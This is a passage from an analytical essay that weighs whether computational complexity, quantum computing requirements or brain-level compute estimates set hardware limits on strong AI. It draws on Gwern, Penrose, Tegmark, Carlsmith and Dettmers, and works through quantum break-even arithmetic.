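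The theorem's low bar causes a separate problem, because a program can beat guessing overall by doing well in a small share of situations and guessing in the rest. If it scored 50 percentage points above chance in 1 percent of situations, it would be half a point above chance overall. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, so they seem to clear the bar already, although van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fall short of it. They could reply that the definition is about what happens as n grows without limit, which no single system can demonstrate, but then the theorem cannot show that any particular system fails. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) objects more generally that complexity theory studies problems as their size grows without limit, while every mind and every computer is finite. NP-hardness alone does not establish the size at which a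 problem becomes unmanageable.

### Hard problems with easy cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and many cases that people care about are much easier. The standard example is SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but computers solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues to someone who declares a particular SAT problem hard without checking whether it is one of the easy ones.

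*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives examples of very large NP-hard problems that have been solved. One planning program solved a SAT problem with 1.46 million variables and about 142 million conditions. Trying every combination would have been hopeless at a tiny fraction of that size. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, people have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. These problems had regularities that software could exploit. Cryptographers try to build problems without such regularities, and for a well-designed cipher the typical case is as hard as the worst. So although many NP-hard problems are easy in practice, learning human behaviour may not be, and finding out requires looking at the data.

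Intractable problems can often be solved approximately. By 2007, according to Gwern, a travelling salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. But this is a weak objection to the Ingenia theorem, which already covers approximation. Under the theorem, even doing slightly better than guessing is intractable on arbitrary data. Similarly, if the distances between cities can be any numbers, guaranteeing a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. Fast methods can guarantee a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest when going through a third city never shortens a trip, as on a real map. Approximation works when the problem has helpful structure, so whether it works here depends on what human data are like.

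The best evidence that human data have such structure is that evolution produced human minds with finite resources, and that children learn to talk and reason like the people around them within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues do not answer this directly in the body of their paper, although they cite their earlier work on intractability and evolution. A defender of their argument could say that evolution, unlike Dr. Ingenia, never had to match a target fixed in advance. This distinction is fair, but it does not apply to children, who have to learn their own community's language and customs.

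The defender could add that evolution has already shaped children's brains, giving them strong inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to pick up some patterns more easily than others. But if so, a learner with the right biases can learn human behaviour from a realistic amount of experience. It remains uncertain whether engineers can find biases that work as well. They have done so for photographs with convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find good biases for human-level AI, but he knows of no proof that it is impossible.

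### Whether hard problems would hold back a finished AI

Other sceptics use complexity theory to argue that an AI, once built, would be limited in what it could achieve. Gwern discusses versions of this argument by the writer Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, and disputes every step of the reasoning. In Gwern's reconstruction, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than people can. The sceptics conclude that the rewards will also be only slightly larger and will add up to little in the long run.

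Gwern's best point is that the limits set by complexity theory apply to people too. Go is formally at least as hard as the NP-hard problems, yet machines play it far better than any human. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

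Gwern is less convincing about constant factors, the differences in speed that complexity theory ignores, such as faster chips and better code. He suggests these could let an AI handle inputs twice or ten times as large, or more. That is plausible for a problem that takes n² steps. But for one that really takes 2ⁿ steps, going from 66 switches to 132 would require a machine about 7 × 10¹⁹ times faster. Constant factors therefore help a lot only when the problem is easier in practice than its worst case.

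Gwern has better examples of people changing a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot does not need good vision if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often gets past encryption by planting hardware or stealing keys instead of solving the difficult mathematics. But Gwern does not show that every hard problem has a workaround. He repeats a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to control whatever processes were too unstable to predict. Von Neumann was lecturing about the weather in about 1950, and people still do not control it.

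Gwern also argues that a small advantage can bring large returns. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2882, and a leading program was rated 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If no game is drawn, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to contests in which the winner takes everything. A small edge also matters unusually much in Gwern's other examples, such as horse races, investing and shipping companies with thin profit margins, and he does not estimate how much of the economy or of science works that way.

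His comparison with animals also shows that brainpower can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans came to dominate the planet. This is only one case, and language and hands also played a part.

Gwern claims that any one of his objections would destroy the sceptics' argument. One sound objection would stop the argument from proving its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. He ends more cautiously, writing that establishing a real limit on AI would require a detailed analysis, from data and algorithms to economic and military results, which the essay does not attempt.

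### Learning in general and learning from people

The Ingenia theorem establishes that, if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no efficient method can learn to do even slightly better than guessing on every pattern that a short, efficient program could predict. Faster hardware would not change that. Any successful learner, including a human brain, needs biases that suit its data. The theorem leaves open whether machine learning can achieve this for human behaviour.

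Some human behaviour is unlearnable. If people encrypt messages with a secret random key as long as the message and never reuse it, nothing can predict the result without the key. But other people cannot predict it either, so it gives no reason to think AI would fall short of humans. A more promising way to repair the proof is to argue that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the outputs of arbitrarily difficult programs. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use paper, the written steps can go into the training data and make the pattern easier to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, or at least identify a part of it that is both important and provably hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn, either.

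Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, which is different from matching them at cognitive work. In the formal definition, an answer counts only if a person might have given it. A chess program that wins with moves no human would consider fails that test, although it plays better than any human.

A proof of tractability would not settle the hardware argument either, because a polynomial-time method can still need more computation than is available. If n were a million, a learning method that took n⁴ steps would need 10²⁴, fewer than the largest training runs of 2025 used. One that took n⁶ steps would need 10³⁶, billions of times more than those runs used, yet complexity theory would classify both methods as tractable.

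## Whether quantum computers or other new machines are needed

Premise 3 of the hardware argument is that no alternative to conventional chips will arrive in time to supply the compute strong AI needs. The commenter in the 2011 thread had quantum computers in mind, which people bring into this debate for two independent reasons. Some think human minds depend on quantum effects, so no conventional machine could match them, however fast. Others think conventional chips will stop improving before quantum computers are ready to replace them.

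### Whether minds depend on quantum effects

The best-known case for a quantum mind comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of formal rules covers basic arithmetic and a computer could apply it, one can write down a true statement G that the rules cannot prove. Penrose then supposes that some program F captures everything a mathematician can establish. If she knows that F is consistent, she can see that F's own statement G is true, although F cannot prove it, so F does not capture everything she can establish. Penrose concludes that human understanding is more than computation.

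The weak point is the assumption that she knows F is consistent. A program that reproduced a mathematician's reasoning would be enormous, and she might have no way of checking it for contradictions. Without that check, she can establish only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched one exactly might be inconsistent.

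An ordinary quantum computer would not supply what Penrose thinks is missing, because a conventional computer can carry out any quantum computation, though sometimes far more slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, find no good evidence that quantum machines can solve problems that conventional ones cannot solve even in principle. Penrose therefore needs new physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates in microtubules, hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin in a cell's internal scaffolding. In their model, tubulin molecules enter a superposition, a quantum combination of two shapes at once, which lasts until an effect of gravity makes it collapse. The step that no computer could reproduce supposedly happens during this collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*,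 give an example in which a billion tubulin molecules, spread over about a thousand neurons, stay in superposition for 500 milliseconds.

A quantum system stays in a superposition of states only while nothing around it carries away information about which state it is in. Physicists call the loss of a superposition in this way decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly it would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a neuron that was both firing and resting would have a million ions in two places at once. A water molecule that hits one of them has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, far smaller than the distance between the two places, so a single collision would reveal where the ion is. With a million ions, the superposition would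 last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but say their model does not use them. They dispute Tegmark's figure for microtubules. The time he calculated is inversely proportional to the distance between the two positions in the superposition. He used the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres, for this distance. Their model only requires atomic nuclei to move by about the diameter of a nucleus, which is about ten million times less. They also treat tubulin as a dipole, with separated positive and negative charges, whereas Tegmark used a net charge. With these changes and one for the surrounding medium, they calculate a time between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

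Even the longer time is only a tenth of a millisecond, thousands of times too short for the example with a billion molecules. Hagan and colleagues reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by suggesting that ordered water and gel shield the microtubules and that the cell's energy supply counteracts decoherence. The model therefore depends on hypotheses about living cells that go well beyond correcting Tegmark's arithmetic. Tegmark's formula also makes superpositions last longer as temperature rises, contrary to experience. Hagan and colleagues fairly criticize this, but their replacement dipole formula has the same dependence on temperature.

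Other replies to Tegmark defend weaker claims. The physicist Henry Stapp, in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), explains that his theory of how thoughts influence the brain does not use the effects that quantum computers rely on. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, accepts that the brain's neural networks cannot work as quantum computers but thinks quantum theory may still help to describe them. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, reject Tegmark's general conclusion and parts of Hagan and colleagues' reply, but also find the Penrose-Hameroff model incompatible with decoherence.

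Quantum effects in the brain would not by themselves make it a quantum computer. Transistors also depend on quantum effects, as commenters point out in the LessWrong thread *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, but a laptop is not a quantum computer. The person who started the thread had heard only amateurs claim that AI would need quantum computing and asked whether any academics agreed. One commenter mentioned David Pearce, who then joined the discussion and predicted that measurements on timescales below a picosecond would find organised quantum states in the brain where others expect noise. But Pearce was mainly concerned with consciousness. He thinks digital computers can never have unified experiences, but strong AI does not require them.

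People can build AI without copying a brain, which weakens the asker's best argument for needing quantum computers. That argument was that simulating a brain in full chemical detail might require quantum chemistry, and the computation this takes on conventional machines rises exponentially with the number of atoms. The asker also expected approximations to be good enough.

Recent work in mathematics, the field Penrose's argument is about, weakens the case that a quantum mind is a practical requirement. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) report in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that the language model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered their main theorem. The researchers chose the question, verified the proofs and worked hard to make them readable, but a program on conventional chips did a large part of the work. Penrose could reply that producing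 a proof is different from understanding it, but strong AI only has to do the work.

### What quantum computers speed up

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, but reading the qubits gives only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before anyone reads the result, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems.

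For a few problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking some widely used codes, the quantum method is exponentially faster than any known conventional one. People cannot do these tasks in their heads, so a machine could match people at cognitive work without being able to do them. For search, optimisation and various parts of machine learning, the usual gain is quadratic, so a job of X² steps takes only X. Any advantage is likely to come only from needing fewer steps, because *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US workshop, says current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform each operation faster than a conventional chip.

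### Getting data in and answers out

Machine learning usually starts with a lot of ordinary data, which a quantum computer would read slowly. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one conventional chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that they thought might exist within decades. It has 10,000 error-corrected qubits, each performing an operation every 10 microseconds. If each operation takes in one bit, the quantum computer reads 1 gigabit per second, while the conventional chip reads 10,000 gigabits per second. The 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example fills 560 gigabits. The conventional chip could read that in about 0.06 seconds, but the quantum computer would need more than nine minutes, and would have to read it all again for the next token.

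Many proposals avoid this overhead by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items at once in superposition. QRAM would need its own error correction and control equipment. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that the conventional processors needed to run it could often solve the original problem themselves.

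Reading out the answer can be just as slow. Quantum methods for solving systems of linear equations, which many proposals for quantum machine learning use, leave the solution in the amplitudes of a quantum state. Thirty qubits have enough amplitudes for a solution with a billion entries, but each run yields only 30 bits. Learning even one bit about every entry would take tens of millions of runs. This is not a problem if the user wants only a summary, such as a single prediction, but ordinary training has to update every parameter.

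### Where a quadratic speed-up breaks even

Quantum operations are slow mainly because qubits are so error-prone. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats error rates of 0.1 to 1 percent per two-qubit operation as realistic for near-term devices. Even at the lower rate, a calculation with a billion such operations would have about a million errors. Error correction spreads each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and checks them continually. Hoefler and colleagues' calculation allows about 1,900 physical qubits for each logical one, so their hypothetical machine would need roughly 19 million. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a basic error-corrected logic operation would take about 170 microseconds on superconducting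 hardware, compared with well under a nanosecond for the equivalent on a conventional chip.

A quadratic speed-up therefore saves time only on very large problems. Suppose a problem takes X² operations on a conventional chip and X operations on a quantum computer. If the machines perform r_c and r_q operations per second, they take X²/r_c and X/r_q seconds. The times are equal when X = r_c/r_q, and each machine then takes r_c/r_q² seconds.

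With 10¹⁵ conventional and 10⁵ quantum operations per second, X is 10¹⁰. The quantum computer breaks even on a problem that takes 10²⁰ conventional steps, which both machines finish in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. The conventional chip is faster on any smaller problem. At 10⁴ quantum operations per second, the break-even point moves to 10²² steps and 10⁷ seconds, about four months. AI calculations would run at closer to this slower rate, because Hoefler and colleagues' machine could multiply only about 10,500 pairs of 16-bit numbers per second.

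One operation per step is a generous assumption. A step often means evaluating a possible solution, which can take thousands of operations. If each step takes m operations on both machines, the break-even time is m times as long. More generally, if the quantum computer reduces X^d steps to X, the break-even time in seconds is

m × (r_c/r_q)^(1/(d−1)) / r_q

The table gives the results for a conventional chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

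| Speed-up | Quantum operations per second | Break-even time at 1 operation per step | Break-even time at 1,000 operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 10⁵ | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 10⁴ | 116 days | 317 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 10⁵ | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 10⁴ | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 10⁵ | 0.02 seconds | 22 seconds |
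| Quartic (d = 4) | 10⁴ | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |

Babbush and colleagues calculated that a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would take 320 days to break even on a realistic task, optimising 512 variables by simulated annealing. In a simpler case that favoured the quantum computer, it broke even after 2.4 hours against one processor core but needed about a year against 3,000 cores. AI training also splits easily across many chips. Against the 100,000 chips of a large training run, the 28 hours in the table would become about 317 years, unless people built many quantum computers as well.

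### Conventional methods that caught up

Some larger claimed speed-ups disappeared when researchers found better conventional algorithms. Chakrabarti and colleagues recount the best-known case. Kerenidis and Prakash proposed a quantum system for recommending things, such as products a customer might like, that seemed exponentially faster than conventional systems. They assumed that the data were already in QRAM. Tang gave a conventional algorithm a comparable starting point, the ability to pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squared size. Its running time then no longer depended directly on the size of the data either. Other researchers later did the same for several more quantum methods.

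A smaller quantum advantage survived for the linear equations that Chakrabarti and colleagues study. The number of times an algorithm must look up the data depends on ρ, which is larger when a matrix has many independent patterns of similar strength. Quantum methods need about ρ look-ups, while the best conventional ones need about ρ⁴. GPT-6.1 Sol discovered a theorem showing that, in the worst case, conventional algorithms cannot do much better. If ρ is 1,000, a quantum method needs roughly a thousand look-ups and a conventional one roughly a trillion. Judging by the table, this quartic speed-up could be useful.

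But the comparison leaves out the time needed to load the data. The hardest matrices in the proof have about ρ² rows and ρ² columns, so they contain about ρ⁴ entries. Writing these into QRAM takes about as many steps as the conventional algorithm takes look-ups. The quantum computer can be faster overall only if it reuses the matrix many times or calculates the entries from a formula. A fixed data set might be reused enough, but the parameters of a network in training change at every step.

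Conventional methods have also caught up with quantum experiments. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a calculation for a standard model of magnetism in which a quantum processor beat brute-force conventional simulation. Other researchers later reproduced the results on conventional computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

### Learning results that point the other way

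Newer results are more favorable to quantum machine learning. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) used a 68-qubit superconducting processor to train generative models, which learn to produce new examples of a pattern. They report that the models learned patterns that conventional computers cannot. Conventional computers can evidently learn the patterns of human language, however, since models trained on conventional chips already write it.

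Danaci and colleagues simulated what they call a contrived learning task, in which the data were quantum states. A conventional analysis would have needed months or years of measurements of these states to match what 30 to 40 noisy qubits achieved by processing them directly. The result could matter for physics experiments, but it does not address learning from ordinary data such as text and images.

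Zhao and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because it applies to ordinary data. In their method, quantum oracle sketching, the quantum computer makes a small adjustment to its state for each item of data and then discards the item. Together, the adjustments gradually approximate the look-up operation that quantum algorithms need, so the method doesn't require QRAM. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can learn certain classification tasks with exponentially less memory than any conventional machine that sees the same number of examples. In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in cells, the method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the conventional methods tested needed ten thousand to a million times as much memory.

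The method saves memory, but its effect on speed is less impressive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional machine with enough memory for the data would take a comparable time and might be faster in practice. Enough memory is often available, since a single rack of NVIDIA's recent hardware can store trillions of numbers. The quantum method also needs a number of samples proportional to NQ²/ε, where N is the size of the data, Q the number of look-ups and ε the allowed error. For a million entries, 100 look-ups and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ samples, which would take 12 days to load at 10⁵ samples per second. The proofs cover linear equations, simple classifiers and a method for summarising data, but do not extend to training deep neural networks.

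*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) adapts the method to current machines and tests it on DNA matching. These machines must be given a complete program in advance, so Markidis built the data into the program, which gives up the proven memory saving. The resulting programs still needed too many successive operations for current machines.

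### Quantum hardware in 2026

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that useful quantum calculations will need far more operations than recent experiments, which used a few thousand to sample the output of random quantum programs. Its estimates are 10⁶ to 10⁹ operations for the first practical uses, such as producing certified random numbers, and 10⁹ to 10¹² for broad usefulness in areas such as chemistry, codebreaking and optimisation. Going from 3,000 operations to 10⁹ takes about 18 doublings, and reaching 10¹² takes about 28.

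At one doubling a year, machines would reach 10⁹ operations in the mid-2040s. Progress could be much faster once error correction works well, because a modest increase in the number of physical qubits per logical qubit then allows much longer calculations. In 2023, the physicist Oskar Painter told IEEE Spectrum that a machine capable of billions of operations on thousands of qubits was at least a decade away. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) still treated the date of a clear advantage on practical tasks as an open question. The sceptics therefore have good reason to doubt that quantum computers will soon supply much of AI's compute.

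### Other kinds of machine

Engineers are also working on alternatives that do not use quantum computation. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons by keeping memory next to the circuits that calculate and by working only when a signal arrives. Analogue chips can store each parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the memory itself does the multiplications and additions of a neural network. Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light.

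How much energy these designs could save depends on where conventional chips use it. If they still use more energy for communication than for computation, as Markov found in 2014, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would less than double a chip's efficiency. A photonic chip that only multiplies would face this limit, although light can also carry data between chips. Neuromorphic and analogue designs could save more because they move parameters less. Converting analogue signals to digital form uses energy, however. Analogue circuits are also noisy, but neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers fairly well.

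The brain is the best evidence that a machine with memory and calculation in the same place can be very efficient. Takahashi's rough figures imply that it performs 10¹⁵ calculations per joule, about 50 times as many as NVIDIA's B200 at its 4-bit peak. The comparison is loose, because a calculation in the brain may not be equivalent to one on a chip.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by not erasing information. Ordinary chips still use far more energy than this minimum, so engineers can remove a lot of other waste before they need reversible computing.

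### When slow alternatives matter

Slow progress on alternatives matters only if conventional chips fall short. Let p be the probability that conventional chips can supply enough compute for strong AI, and a the probability that an alternative arrives in time if they cannot. The probability that some kind of hardware is sufficient is

p + (1 − p) × a

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that conventional chips are enough for strong AI. Adding a 50 percent chance that quantum computers would work if conventional chips don't raises the total only to 95 percent. For someone who starts at 20 percent, the same addition raises the total to 60 percent. Bad news about quantum computers should therefore matter much more to people who expect strong AI to depend on them than to people who expect conventional chips to be enough. Grabowska and Gunia list several writers who linked superintelligence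 to quantum computing, starting with Bostrom in 1998. Their doubts about that route do not affect forecasts based on conventional chips.

Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, was thinking of conventional machines when he explained in 2017 why he had begun to take AI risk more seriously. He wrote in *Quickies* that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with much faster computers and more data. He did not know how much more of human ability AI might match with "a few more orders of magnitude in processing power".

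## How much computing strong AI needs

Premise 1 of the hardware argument needs a figure for how much compute strong AI requires. Most people who have estimated this start from the human brain, because it is the only thing certain to be capable of the full range of cognitive work. Their estimates of the computing speed needed to run a strong AI differ by a factor of up to about 100 million. Dettmers made one of the highest estimates a decade before his essay on GPUs.

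### Dettmers's count

In *Brain vs Deep Learning*, Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He was replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had reached a much lower figure by multiplying the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by the rate at which neurons fire. Dettmers thought this left out most of the brain's computation. Researchers had recently found that dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives signals, process those signals themselves before the neuron fires. He therefore treated each neuron as something like a small convolutional network.

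His total comes from a single multiplication, which Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, takes apart:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The first two numbers are how many neurons the brain has and how many times per second each one fires. Every neuron has about 10,000 synapses, and each synapse counts five times because its effect lasts for five time steps. The last bracket covers the dendrites, 50 per neuron with five branches each, again over five time steps. Dettmers regards the result as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation inside the neuron and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

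Dettmers then estimated when a computer would catch up. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark that stresses memory and communication, which left it about 21 doublings short. The gap would close in 2053 if performance doubled every 1.8 years, or in 2078 if it doubled every three years. He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

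Byrnes objects mainly to multiplying the two brackets. This implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although any given branch has only a small fraction of the synapses. A sensible program would calculate each synapse's effect on its own branch and then combine the branches, so it would add the two numbers, which reduces the computation by a factor of nearly 250. The formula also pairs each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it, reducing the computation by up to another factor of 25. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment, which allows roughly another tenfold reduction.

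Altogether, Byrnes thinks the figure is about 50,000 times too high. Correcting for that would reduce it to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but he asks readers not to treat this as his own estimate, because he has only criticised one calculation. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident in the criticism than ever.

The choice of five time steps is also questionable. Dettmers started from the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object and converted this into steps at video's frame rate of 30 per second. But the formula uses 200 steps per second, so five steps last only 25 milliseconds. Using 30 steps per second throughout would cut the total almost sevenfold.

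### Carlsmith's estimates

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, studied the same question for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

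The method he trusts most counts the spikes (electrical pulses) that arrive at synapses and assigns some number of operations to each. Dettmers's formula can be rearranged into the same form, which shows where the two differ.

| | Dettmers | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Operations per spike | 6,250 | 1 to 100 |
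| Total FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith and Dettmers agree about the synapses. They differ most on the firing rate, where Carlsmith has much better evidence, based on the energy that spikes use. He cites a calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Some neurons do fire more than 100 times a second, but the average neuron cannot. Dettmers could reply that a simulation has to update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. Many programs do waste work in this way, but Carlsmith regards that as an engineering problem, not a fact about what the brain's tasks require.

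The number of operations per spike is harder to settle. If a spike merely raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, one addition is enough to represent it. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects, but it may be too low. Researchers who trained an artificial network to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the brain's outer layer, needed seven layers of 128 units each, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. Carlsmith notes that a model of this kind could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate supports Dettmers's figure better than his own formula does. However, it is based on what one type of network needs to copy a neuron, and much of what the network copies may make no difference to thinking.

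Carlsmith's second method, described in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), scales up from a task machines already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that full human skill would take 100 times as much and that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He admits that he largely made up the percentages. Estimates that scale up from the retina vary even more, from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

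As a rough physical check, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit, or about six bits for each of Dettmers's operations. Real neurons are far less efficient. Carlsmith cites a study by Laughlin and colleagues which found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy per bit. At that efficiency, 20 watts is enough for between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. A bit is not a FLOP, and the brain may compute in ways that erase very little, so Carlsmith does not treat the physical limit as a strict ceiling. Still, it would be surprising if the right number were far above 10²¹, even though Dettmers describes his estimate as a lower bound.

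None of these estimates covers memory, the constraint Dettmers stresses most, but Carlsmith's sources allow a rough calculation. One of them estimates that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, which would fit in the fast memory of 3 to 30 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, at 20 terabytes per rack. Reading a synapse's value each time a spike reaches it takes 6 to 590 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of 2 to about 180 H100s. Chips read scattered values inefficiently, so the true requirement would be much higher. But even if 99 percent of the bandwidth were wasted, about 18,000 H100s would be enough, and developers already train on larger clusters.

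### Simulating a brain and matching it

Carlsmith asks how much compute would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, that is, to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs. Reproducing the way the brain does this usually takes far more compute. A pocket calculator can add two numbers almost instantly, but a program that simulated the voltage on each of its transistors would need many thousands of operations to get the same sum.

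The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulation includes. Carlsmith reports estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

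Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. An estimate based on the brain, if sound, is therefore an upper bound on the computing strong AI needs, but the hardware argument requires a lower bound. Dettmers does call his figure a lower bound, but it applies to simulating a brain, and an AI could need less computing. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought Dettmers's analysis became much more reasonable if one read "AGI" as a simulated brain.

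Dettmers anticipated this objection. He called it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understands how the brain learns, and noted that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine it. He also complained that the claim is unfalsifiable, because the only way to prove it is to find such an algorithm. That complaint is reasonable against anyone who treats better algorithms as a certainty. But it doesn't establish a minimum amount of computing for strong AI, because not knowing whether a more efficient method exists doesn't show that there is none.

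Language models now provide a partial test. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generates 46 tokens a second using about 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range and about 170 million times less than Dettmers's figure. Models of this size are not strong AI, but they do cognitive work such as writing fluent prose and translating between languages. Dettmers fairly pointed out in 2015 that naming the objects in isolated photographs was only the first step towards seeing as people do, and someone could say the same about language and thought.

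Neuroscientists also understand the brain too poorly for anyone to be confident in these estimates. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. He takes this as a reason to treat all such estimates, including his own, as tentative.

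In later comments on LessWrong, Dettmers went further and called AGI physically impossible with classical computers. He argued that silicon could never match the density of computation the brain achieves on about 20 watts, because a chip that dense would overheat and manufacturers cannot stack layers reliably enough to build it. He thought conventional hardware could realistically provide two more orders of magnitude, and networks designed to spread better over many chips could add one or two.

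This is a good argument against putting a human-level AI in a skull-sized box. For a machine that fills a building, density matters mainly because of the time signals take to travel, and signals travel slowly in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, so crossing 10 centimetres takes a millisecond. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond.

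Dettmers has a stronger case when he says that network capacity between chips scales badly and that adding GPUs can even slow training. In theory, 50,000 Blackwell GPUs at their 4-bit peak would reach his 10²¹ FLOP/s and draw around 50 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. But they would reach only a small fraction of that speed on the benchmark he used in 2015.

### From running to training

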